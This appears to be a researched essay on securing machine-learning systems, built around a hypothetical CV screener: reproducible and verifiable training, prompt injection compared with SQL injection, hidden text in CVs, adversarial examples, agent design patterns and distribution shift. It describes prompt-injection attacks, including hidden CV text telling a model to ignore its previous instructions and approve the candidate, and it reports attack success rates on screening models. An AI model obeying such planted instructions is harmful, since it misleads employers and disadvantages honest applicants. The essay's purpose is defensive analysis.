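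The 48 projects contain 82.6 million of the roughly 392 million lines, and the 11,508 packages they depend on contain the rest. For every line in a project the operator chose, these dependencies add nearly four from projects the operator didn't choose.

The total is a rough guide. Cesarano and Monperrus didn't follow the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, so they missed some code. But they counted whole projects, and a company may run only a small part of each, or not need some of the 48 at all. The CV screener, for instance, doesn't need a document search.

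Even so, their figures count against treating AI security as a separate field. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages programs and collects logs. Reproducible builds work on this code as they do on other software. The CV company can use libraries that several parties have built and compared, even if nobody can repeat the training that runs on top of them. An attacker would then have fewer places from which to interfere with the training.

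### Is training inherently irreproducible?

Hatta describes work in which Chen, Wen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. They recorded the random choices of the first run and replayed them, and modified the parts of the software that caused other differences. Their results suggest that Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling training "inherently non-reproducible".

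There is also evidence from larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU) covering training from end to end. In one kernel, each group of processing units keeps its own subtotal, and the GPU then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown. Its engineers wanted repeatable runs mainly for debugging, because they can more easily find the cause of a sudden jump in the loss if they can reproduce it. This is the developer's own account, and confirming it for a whole training run would require the same data, code and type of hardware. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that deterministic training is increasingly standard practice at companies.

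Repeatability usually costs some speed, though the published figures cover different tasks:

| What the software repeats exactly | Loss of speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One part of training, the backward pass of attention | Up to 37.9% | Qiang and colleagues |
| Matrix multiplication when running a model | About 20% | Yang and colleagues |
| Running the model Qwen3-8B, first version of the software | About 61.5% | Hatta |
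| Running a language model, improved version | About 34% | Hatta |

These slowdowns are shrinking. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that the deterministic backward pass ran up to 1.28 times as fast as before. Yang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in 27 kernels, and 19 of them ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order.

An auditor also has to closely match the developer's hardware and software. PyTorch, the training library, has a deterministic mode, but Yang and colleagues note that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Two implementations can each be deterministic and still produce different results from each other. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports the same pattern when running trained models. Results were identical when the GPU model, software versions and settings stayed fixed, but major library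 updates shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

Training resembles an ordinary build more than Cesarano and Monperrus suggest. Neither is reliably reproducible by default, but engineers can make both reproducible with enough work. They differ more in the computing they require and in access to the inputs. Volunteers can recompile a program on their own computers, but repeating a training run takes about as much computing as the original. Hatta wants reproducibility to do for AI what open-source licences did for software, yet he accepts that most organisations can't be expected to provide it for a trillion-weight model at 2026 prices. An auditor also needs the exact training data, because similar data would produce different weights, and the developer may have no legal right to share them.

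The CV company can't repeat the training of its base model, but its own fine-tuning is a much smaller job. It could run its script on the same type of GPU at two cloud providers, with the same software and deterministic settings, and compare the hashes of the resulting models. A mismatch could mean that someone had tampered with one of the runs, while a match would rule out tampering by a single provider. But the comparison wouldn't detect the 250 applications that a labeller with a grudge had marked "hired", because both runs would learn from them. Reproducible builds also fail to detect malicious source code, though a reviewer at least has some chance of spotting it.

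### Repeating only part of the work

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps separately. The company could use a second machine to repeat the preparation of the applications for training and, later, the conversion of the finished model to a compressed format. Matching hashes would show that nobody had tampered with either step. The training itself would remain unverified, so an attacker could still plant a backdoor there.

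For that remaining step, they mention checking whether a second run gives statistically similar results. An auditor might accept a model if its error rate fell within the range produced by runs that follow the agreed procedure. This check could expose a supplier who trained on half the promised data, but it would be much less likely to catch a backdoor, which can leave the error rate normal.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how to get an exact match when two machines add numbers in different orders. The trainer calculates with extra precision and then rounds, which removes most small discrepancies. Some remain, because 2.4999 and 2.5001 are almost equal but round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded certain values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

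The trainer also hashes the model's state at regular points during training and combines these hashes into one. If the auditor gets a different combined hash, the two compare their hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 10,000 saved states, they need at most 14 comparisons to find where their results first differ. A judge or other third party then has to examine only that part of the run.

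The method worked for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. The CV company's model is nearly 70 times as large as that language model. The auditor still has to repeat the training on the same data, and a perfect match proves only that the trainer followed the declared procedure.

### Proof without repeating the training

Hardware attestation removes the need for the second run. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to tamper with. The chip hashes the code loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key tied to the hardware. The CV company could use the signed hash to check from another country that a rented machine had run its training script unaltered.

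The company would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken the isolation. It also wouldn't learn whether the script and data were harmless. Akgül, Borg and colleagues add in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that attestation alone can't settle disputes about which data went into training. Cesarano and Monperrus consider the approach promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

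Akgül and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, a short value that fixes its contents without disclosing them. The trainer then proves that the released model was trained from a public starting model on the committed data, using the declared procedure. The CV company could use this to satisfy a customer's auditor without handing over anyone's application.

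The proof covers only fine-tuning methods that train a small set of additional weights, and it replaces some calculations with approximations that are easier to prove. Akgül and colleagues report that each training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps one after another would take about 5 to 9 hours. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. These figures need independent confirmation because they come from a preprint whose survey of earlier work includes off-topic material on Wi-Fi sensing and handwriting recognition.

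Even a flawless proof would cover only the link between the inputs and the result. It would still be valid if the committed dataset contained the 250 false applications or if the public starting model had a backdoor.

### Release claims and AI bills of materials

Tan and colleagues propose a less ambitious approach that companies could adopt with existing tools. A supplier attaches signed claims to each model. Training claims cover how it was made, including the data, code, software versions and settings. Release claims cover what it contains and how to use it safely, including the file format, scan results and the permissions it needs. Before a model enters a company's systems, a program checks the claims and admits the model, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

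In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The program sets the model aside and records what is missing. An engineer can then ask for a safer format or proper signatures. This process would prevent many careless mistakes, but the paper is a position paper and reports no test results. A signed claim may still be false, and Tan and colleagues say that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor.

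The release claims take the form of an AI bill of materials, which extends the usual inventory of software components to models and datasets. Tan and colleagues use CycloneDX, an inventory format with a version for machine learning. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular base model, a company with such inventories could quickly find which of its products used that model. But Cesarano and Monperrus object that these documents describe individual components without linking them into a complete history of how the model was made.

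An inventory also can't prove that it is complete. The CV company could list its training script, its libraries, its 50,000 applications and the hash of its base model. But it could list only what the publisher had chosen to disclose about the base model's training data.

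## Can a model's inputs be validated like those of other software?

Even with sound training data and a verified training run, the CV company has to feed its model text written by strangers. Most programs also have to accept input from strangers, and the defence against SQL injection shows how safely they can do it.

### How parameterised queries stop SQL injection

Suppose recruiters at the company look up applicants by surname. A carelessly written program builds its database query by pasting whatever the recruiter typed between two quotation marks:

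`SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This works until someone searches for O'Brien. The database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark, can't interpret the remaining letters and returns an error. An attacker can exploit the same mistake by typing `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, which produces this query:

`SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'`

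The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true for every row and the database returns every applicant's score.

The programmer could refuse any input that contains an apostrophe, but then nobody could find O'Brien. A parameterised query solves both problems:

`SELECT name, score FROM applicants WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this command with a question mark in place of the surname, and the database works out the command's structure. The program sends the surname separately, as a value that can't change the command. The database can therefore search for O'Brien correctly, and it treats the attacker's text as a surname that matches nobody.

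This works even if nobody recognises the attack. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Other flaws have similar remedies. For example, some ARM processors tag memory by purpose and enforce the distinction.

### Why a prompt offers no such separation

The CV screener also joins trusted text to untrusted text, because its prompt consists of the company's instruction followed by the CV. In David C's example, an applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. From the whole prompt, the model calculates

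P(next token | instruction, CV)

The instruction and the CV form a single sequence, and any token in it can affect the prediction. The database determines what the command is before it uses the surname, but the model has no such step before it processes the CV.

Training a model with a chat template makes it less likely to obey instructions in the CV but doesn't rule it out. The template marks where the instruction ends and the CV begins, and a well-designed tokenizer can stop applicants from forging those marks. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the model learns only from training examples to give more weight to text after one mark than after another. David C describes such methods as laying the concepts of instruction and data over a technology that doesn't distinguish between them. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

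David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy attack, someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting on their behalf. For example, a job applicant might trick a program that can read every file into sending them a rival's CV. Programmers can fix an ordinary program by making it check whose request it is carrying out. A language model can't make that check reliably, so he wants designers to assume that it will sometimes fail and to limit the consequences.

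His argument shows that models lack the mechanism that stopped SQL injection. It doesn't show how often attacks must succeed, and a model that obeyed one hidden command in a million might be good enough for screening CVs. Current models seem far less reliable than that. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested attacks on CV screening with 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job advertisements. The models had to label each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the label at all. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

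Mu and colleagues also tested two defences:

| Defence | Reduction in attacks | Increase in false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the model in the prompt | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Training it to detect foreign instructions | 15.4% | 10.4% |

Together the two defences reduced attacks by 26.3%, but they also wrongly rejected more honest applicants. Parameterised queries have no comparable drawback, and they handle names like O'Brien better than before.

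Other researchers train models to follow only the text in an instruction slot and ignore commands in a data slot. *AgentSys* (2026) calls this approach fundamental but warns that as models get better at following instructions, they become more susceptible to prompt injection.

### What applicants hide in their CVs

People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes an application for a legal and compliance job at a captioning company. The application contained about 1,500 characters of white text on a white background, with instructions for AI systems to ignore earlier commands and rate the applicant as highly qualified.

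*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which Duke University publicised, examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text that the researchers' detectors flagged as manipulative. At that rate, the CV company can expect about 50 such CVs a year if it receives 5,000 applications.

In over 90% of the manipulated CVs, applicants had added lists of skills or invented experience in white or tiny letters, but no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection and count it as prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, in which the model follows the text as an instruction, fewer than five of the company's 50 cases would qualify.

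This weakens the comparison with SQL injection in a way that David C doesn't discuss. Even if a perfect equivalent of the parameterised query stopped models from ever obeying commands in a CV, the hidden skills would still work, because they are data that the model is supposed to take into account. Most of the manipulation that Zhang and colleagues found is closer to lying on a form than to taking over a program, and a parameterised query doesn't stop anyone from entering a false surname.

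Hidden text is easier to validate than text in general because the company can specify the problem, which is that a program extracts words from the PDF that a human reader wouldn't see. HireEZ now uses both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors. One looks for letters smaller than about 4 points, colours close to the background and areas with almost no visible ink, then asks a language model whether the text looks like deliberate manipulation. The other gives a model pictures of the pages along with the extracted text and asks it to find the differences.

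The company could also turn each page into a picture and extract the words from that. This would remove most invisible text, whatever its content. As with parameterised queries, nobody would have to recognise an attack or judge the applicant's motives. A command or false claim in ordinary black type would remain, but a recruiter who opened the CV could at least see it.

The study doesn't show how much harm hidden text does. *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026), a Russian news report about it, notes that the data didn't record who passed the selection and that the researchers deliberately didn't test attacks on a working recruitment system. Some applicants may also have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

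### Do CISA and NIST disagree with the NCSC?

Two US agencies see bad input to a model as a more familiar problem than David C does. In CISA's 2023 article, Lai and Spring liken inputs that cause misclassification to improper input validation, CWE-20 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software weaknesses. In its January 2026 draft for predictive AI, NIST advises organisations to parse incoming data for "system level commands", much as they identify SQL injection.

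Lai and Spring's examples involve image classifiers, which don't follow written instructions, so the article doesn't contradict David C on prompt injection. Their view that such attacks differ in practice from ordinary bad input also fits his, because he agrees that SQL injection and prompt injection look alike but objects to treating them alike.

NIST's advice makes sense for many predictive models. Suppose a screener converts each CV into 20 numbers, such as years of experience, and calculates a score from them. A sentence in the CV telling the screener to approve the candidate would have no special effect, because nothing in the system follows instructions written in English. A database command in the same CV could still harm the software that stores the CV, but programmers know how to guard against this.

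But NIST's examples include CV screening, which the CV company does with a language model. Its engineers could follow the draft, search each CV for system commands and wrongly conclude that they had dealt with prompt injection. The January draft doesn't warn readers about this gap under this control. NIST plans separate guidance for generative AI and says organisations can combine it with this guidance, so the gap may close.

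The agencies also mean different things by defending against SQL injection. NIST means identifying an attack, while David C means using parameterised queries, which prevent the harm without identifying the attack. Identification was always the weaker defence, even for databases. For language models, David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

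Both still see some value in detecting failed attacks. NIST points out that a command that can't run may still draw a response that helps the attacker refine the next attempt. David C recommends logging unusual activity, because attackers will probably need several attempts to succeed. Detection would help less at the CV company, because it built its screener on a public model. An applicant who knew which model it was could practise on a copy at home and submit only the CV that worked. The company's fine-tuned model would behave somewhat differently from the copy, but the company's logs would show none of the practice.

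### Adversarial examples in images

Researchers have studied bad input to image classifiers for over a decade, and have defined one version of the problem precisely. Let x be a picture with the correct label y, and let f give the model's label for it. An attacker looks for a small change δ to the picture such that

f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Each xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel. The bound ε limits how much the attacker may change each value, so that a person would still give the picture the same label.

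RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on slightly altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The usual bound, written 8/255, lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If each can take 17 values, a single picture has 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions, too many for anyone to list the ones a model misclassifies.

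A general rule would be better than a list, but it is hard to write. Every altered version is a valid picture of the right size and format, and some are bad because the model mislabels them. To find those directly, a validation program would have to know the correct labels, in which case it could replace the model.

A simple linear model shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose it computes a score w·x, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

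ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

If every weight has a size of 0.01, the score rises by 0.031 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96, because the attacker makes all 3,072 changes push it in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, since most of the changes would cancel out. Image classifiers aren't linear, but they often behave almost linearly over small changes, and the attacker can use the gradient to find which way to move each value.

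The best-studied defence is adversarial training, which changes the loss that the developer minimises:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), where the maximum is over all δ within the bound

For each training picture, the developer searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered picture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 models trained this way. The table compares the most robust of its CIFAR-10 models with older entries from RobustBench, all tested with about the same bound on the change.

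| Model | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarially trained model from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% |

This is progress, but an attacker can still fool the best of these models on about a quarter of the pictures. The defence also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of these right, while the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes. Part of the gap comes from differences in architecture, but Bunzel found that defended CIFAR-10 models still did 7.6 percentage points worse on average than undefended ones with the same or a similar architecture.

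These percentages are only a rough guide to the risk in practice. The test assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers seldom seem to work that way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites criticism that the standard attack, AutoAttack, alters pictures enough to make detection easy. But real attackers don't have to stay within the bound. The phishers who stretched and cropped logos changed far more than 8 steps in 255, so even a model with a perfect score on this test could miss their pages.

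### Limiting what the model can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, cite the long struggle with adversarial examples as a reason not to wait for a model that resists every attack. Detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed tests but have proved vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025). Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that an attack on the model will succeed, and design the surrounding system so that untrusted text, once the model has read it, cannot trigger any harmful action.

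They describe six ways to arrange this:

| Pattern | What the designer does | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | Fixes the sequence of actions before the model reads untrusted text | Change the content that those actions handle |
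| Map-reduce | Has a separate model call process each document and return a restricted answer | Distort the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | Keeps untrusted text from the model that can act, and has a second model without tools read it | Falsify what the second model reports |
| Code then execute | Has the model write a program for the task before anyone opens the untrusted text | Change the content that the program handles |
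| Context minimisation | Removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step that used those words |

Suppose someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. A model writes a three-line program that reads the calendar, has another model format the entries, and emails the result to the boss's address. If a calendar entry contains a hidden command to send the schedule elsewhere, the command can't change the recipient, because the program already fixes the address, but it could still change the email's text.

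In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a system of this kind called CaMeL. David C regards their paper as one of the first major publications on preventing harm from prompt injection through design. In CaMeL, an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and applies rules about where each piece of data may go. The rules come only from the user's request, so nothing in an email or web page can change them.

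These ideas are old in computer security. Operating systems have long used privilege separation, in which a small trusted process holds the sensitive permissions and the processes that handle untrusted input must ask it to perform privileged operations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare fixing a plan in advance to control-flow integrity, an established way to stop attackers from diverting a running program. Here the untrusted component is a language model. This supports the adaptation claim, since conventional principles still work once designers stop treating the model as a trusted part of their own software.

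How well they work depends on the system. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent, a tool that restricts what an agent may do, reportedly reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on one set of tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that run commands on a computer. Neither Progent nor a simplified control modelled on CaMeL reduced successful attacks by a distinguishable amount. Progent also lowered the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. Only a model trained to ignore commands in data was measurably more secure. The researchers adapted both controls to their own setting and warn against applying the results to every version of them. The controls may have performed poorly because a command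 line lets an agent do almost anything through a single tool, which makes it hard to write rules that block the attacks and still permit the work.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness to gain security, and doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action restores some flexibility, but they warn that tired reviewers will approve unsafe actions.

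### What design can do for the CV screener

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an assistant that ranks CVs. In the simplest design, one prompt contains all the CVs, and an applicant can hide a command in their CV to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. In a safer design, a separate model call reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. An ordinary program then ranks the applicants. An applicant can no longer use hidden commands to harm the others, but can still raise their own score.

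The CV company already scores each CV separately. It should also deny the model access to email and other applicants' files, and ensure that the next program accepts only a number between 0 and 100 from the model. A valid score is much easier to specify than a valid CV, so the company can strictly validate the model's output even though it can't do the same for the input.

After all this, an attacker can still get a score of 100. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are not very worried about this, because an applicant could also improve their ranking by sending a good-looking CV. But a recruiter can ask about false claims in an interview, and can't ask about a hidden command unless someone finds it. Limiting a model's actions also helps an email assistant more than a screener. The worst thing a hijacked email assistant can do is send private messages to a stranger, and the designer can prevent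 that. The screener's only job is to judge applicants, and a false score is the main harm that an applicant would want to cause.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A model reading job applicants' CVs shouldn't be able to read other applicants' files, because the applicants themselves can't. On a strict reading, it also shouldn't decide who gets an interview after reading the CVs. The company could use the model's scores only to choose which applications a recruiter reads first, but the recruiter would still have to read all of them, so the company would lose much of the time it hoped to save. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

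## Is it a security problem when the data change and the code does not?

Suppose the CV company has limited what its screener can do, checked every file and stored the files where nobody can alter them. The screener works well in its first month. Two years later the files are identical, but applicants now write their CVs with chatbots, the company hires for different jobs, and the scores have become less reliable.

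Let P(x, y) be the joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning how often each input x occurs together with each correct answer y. Distribution shift is a difference between this distribution in training and in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The difference can arise in several ways, often at the same time:

- The inputs change. People from a country with a different style of CV begin to apply. P(x) is different, though any given CV is as good or bad as it was before.
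- The label frequencies change. In a recession, more qualified people apply. P(y) is different, though a qualified applicant's CV looks the same as before.
- The relation between inputs and labels changes. A fluent CV used to suggest a careful writer, but it means less once a chatbot can write one for anybody. P(y | x) is different, even for a CV with exactly the same words.

Papers define "concept drift" differently. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of malware detectors, uses the term for any difference that makes a model obsolete. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites a narrower definition that covers only changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

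### A detector that gets worse without changing

Say a malware detector catches 95% of known attacks. Then a new kind of attack appears, of which it catches only 30%, and grows to a fifth of all attacks. The overall detection rate is now

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 76% + 6% = 82%

Of every 100 attacks, 18 get through instead of 5, and 14 of those 18 are of the new kind. But every check on the code gives the same result as before. The signature is valid, the libraries have no known flaws, and anyone who repeats the build gets the same hash. These results correctly show that nobody has tampered with the detector.

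A change in label frequencies can make a detector's alarms less reliable even when it tells malicious files from harmless ones as well as before. Suppose the detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless files. If 100 files in every 1,000 are malicious, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9 false ones. If attacks become rarer, so that 100 files in every 10,000 are malicious, it raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Staff who find that about half the alarms are false may start to ignore them.

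### How random tests hid the decay

Researchers often test a malware detector by pooling several years of apps, training on a random part and testing on the rest. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, so a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training data. This raises the detector's test score, because many of the test programs are variants of ones it was trained on. In real use, it would have to detect families that didn't exist when it was trained.

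Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
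| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

They also found studies whose harmless and malicious apps came from different years. A detector can do well on such data by working out an app's age, for instance from the Android functions the app uses, without learning anything about malware.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, with 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. It trains ordinary detectors on the 2013 apps and tests them on later years. It also tests a method that retrains every month, after experts have labelled up to 400 new apps. The table gives average F1 scores, as percentages, for detectors that examine an app's files without running it.

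| Detector | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, a standard method, trained once | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Method with monthly retraining | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |

Retraining evidently helps a great deal, though the two rows don't isolate its effect because they use different learning methods. It doesn't restore the original performance, and the extended version of the earlier study, *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise found that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time.

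The first row exaggerates the practical danger, because no sensible company would rely on a detector from 2013 for twelve years. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports results over a more realistic period. A standard detector's F1 score fell from 0.948 on malware and harmless programs from mid-2023 to 0.905 on those from the second half of 2024. A company that replaced its detector every year or so would probably see a modest decline between replacements.

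*Moirae* (2026) reports a detector that largely avoids the problem. It uses AI agents to examine apps and needs no training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector's fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. But if the models behind the agents were trained on text published after 2021, that text may have described some of this malware. The test would then make the mistake Pendlebury and colleagues warned about, because the models' training data would partly cover the period being tested.

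The size of the decay also depends on how researchers choose their apps. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets that cover the same years and follow all of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one than on the other, possibly because the creators of the higher-scoring dataset counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, while the creators of the other required 4. Malware that 15 products recognise may be easier to catch. So there is good evidence that detectors decay, but no single rate of decay that a company could use for planning.

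### Who causes the change

Much distribution shift happens without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a data supplier may change its cleaning procedures or the meaning of a field without telling anyone, and the change can enter the customer's next dataset unnoticed. In Kamol and colleagues' data, harmless apps changed more than malware did, probably because Android and programmers' habits changed.

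An attacker can wait for such a change and exploit it. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) mentions malware writers who exploit newly introduced Android services. When Google adds a service, honest programmers start to use it, and so can criminals. A detector trained before then has no examples of either kind of app, so its classifications of them are partly guesses until someone retrains it. The criminals don't have to cause the change, and they need to know only the detector's rough age to take advantage of it.

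If a system retrains on its inputs, an attacker can also cause the shift. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, described such a case in 2018. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report that a message it blocked was not spam. Spammers used accounts they controlled to report large amounts of their own spam as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let it through. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but the count doesn't show how much spam got through.

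This is data poisoning of a system already in use. Access control doesn't stop it, because every account holder is allowed to make such reports.

The CV screener is less exposed than Gmail's filter because the company chooses the labels itself, while spammers supplied both the messages and the labels to Gmail. The company would lose this protection if it let the model label its own training data, which is tempting because it is cheap.

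*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) studies a partly automatic method of this kind. Experts label a small number of selected files, chiefly those that are informative or that the detector classifies with low confidence. The detector then labels the files it classifies with high confidence. The researchers report that this cut manual labelling by up to 90%, with performance comparable to that of a detector updated with new data labelled entirely by experts. They also warn that wrong automatic labels can spread errors.

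An attacker could exploit this weakness. If the detector confidently labels a new malicious program "harmless", experts are unlikely to examine it, and the detector automatically adds it to the training data with that label. The next version of the detector will then be even more likely to accept similar programs.

### When the provider changes the model

When a company uses a model on someone else's servers, the provider may also replace the model while the company's own code and data stay the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%.

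Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton disputed what the test measured. The first version of the study had used only prime numbers. When they tried other numbers, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither seemed to be working out the answer. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the test didn't show a loss of ability.

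The 84% and 51% scores come from a later version of the study, in which half the numbers were prime. Always answering "not prime" would score 50% on that test, so the June result of 51% fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result fits it less well, because 84% is much higher than any fixed answer would score.

The change in behaviour may matter more to a customer than its explanation. A program that relied on the March model's answers would have behaved differently in June, even if nobody at the company had changed the program's code. If the program were a security filter, it might have let through attacks that it used to block.

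Cesarano and Monperrus write that users could not select the earlier version. This was true for people using ChatGPT in a browser, but developers could request dated versions of GPT-4 by name, which is how the researchers compared two of them. The large providers' programming interfaces generally offer fixed versions, alongside general names that refer to whichever model is newest. A developer can therefore pin a version, as programmers do with a library.

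Pinning a hosted model gives weaker assurance than pinning a library. The customer never receives the weights, so it can't check their hash and has to trust the provider's label. Providers also retire old versions, so customers eventually have to move to newer ones. The CV company runs its model from its own files, so it can detect any change to it with a hash check, and nobody can withdraw the old version.

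Pinning protects the company from changes to the model, but the pinned model fits new applicants less well each year. Before accepting a newer version, the company can run both versions on the same past applications and examine the cases where they disagree. Software teams already do something similar when they test an update before installing it.

### Quality or security?

Some people would object that most of this is a quality problem. If a detector is out of date, nobody has broken in or altered anything. The product has got worse, and its maintainers should deal with that, not the security team.

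The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws for decades, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. It lists software defects, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and "environmental changes" among the possible causes. Under this definition, a vulnerability can arise without any change to the code.

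Under the definition, a shift counts as a vulnerability only if someone can now violate a security policy. Suppose the company's policy is that malicious files must not run on its computers. When the detection rate falls from 95% to 82%, more attackers can violate that policy, so the shift has created a vulnerability or made one worse. If the CV screener misjudges honest applicants whose CVs have an unfamiliar layout, the company loses good candidates and may treat them unfairly, but no security policy is involved. But if applicants discover that the layout always gets a high score and copy it, they can control their own results, which the company presumably meant to prevent.

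The objector can fairly reply that the word "implicit" makes the definition too broad. Almost any failure breaks some unstated expectation, and a security team can't be responsible for all of them. A narrower test would be whether someone could gain by exploiting the change. Malware detection would nearly always pass this test, because people are always trying to get past the detector, but much of the CV screener's natural decline would not.

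Ordinary security has long dealt with similar problems. An encryption key that was long enough twenty years ago may be too short now because computers are faster. Antivirus companies keep updating their lists of known malware because an old list catches less and less. Security teams regard both as part of their job, although nothing in the old program has changed. This supports the adaptation claim, that existing practice can cover machine learning with some changes. NIST seems to take a similar view in its draft for predictive AI, which lists quality metrics and real-time monitoring as examples of security controls.

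### What monitoring can detect

The most direct way to notice a decline is to keep measuring accuracy, but this requires correct labels for recent data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more reliable than the alternatives, but says the information it needs is generally lacking for malware.

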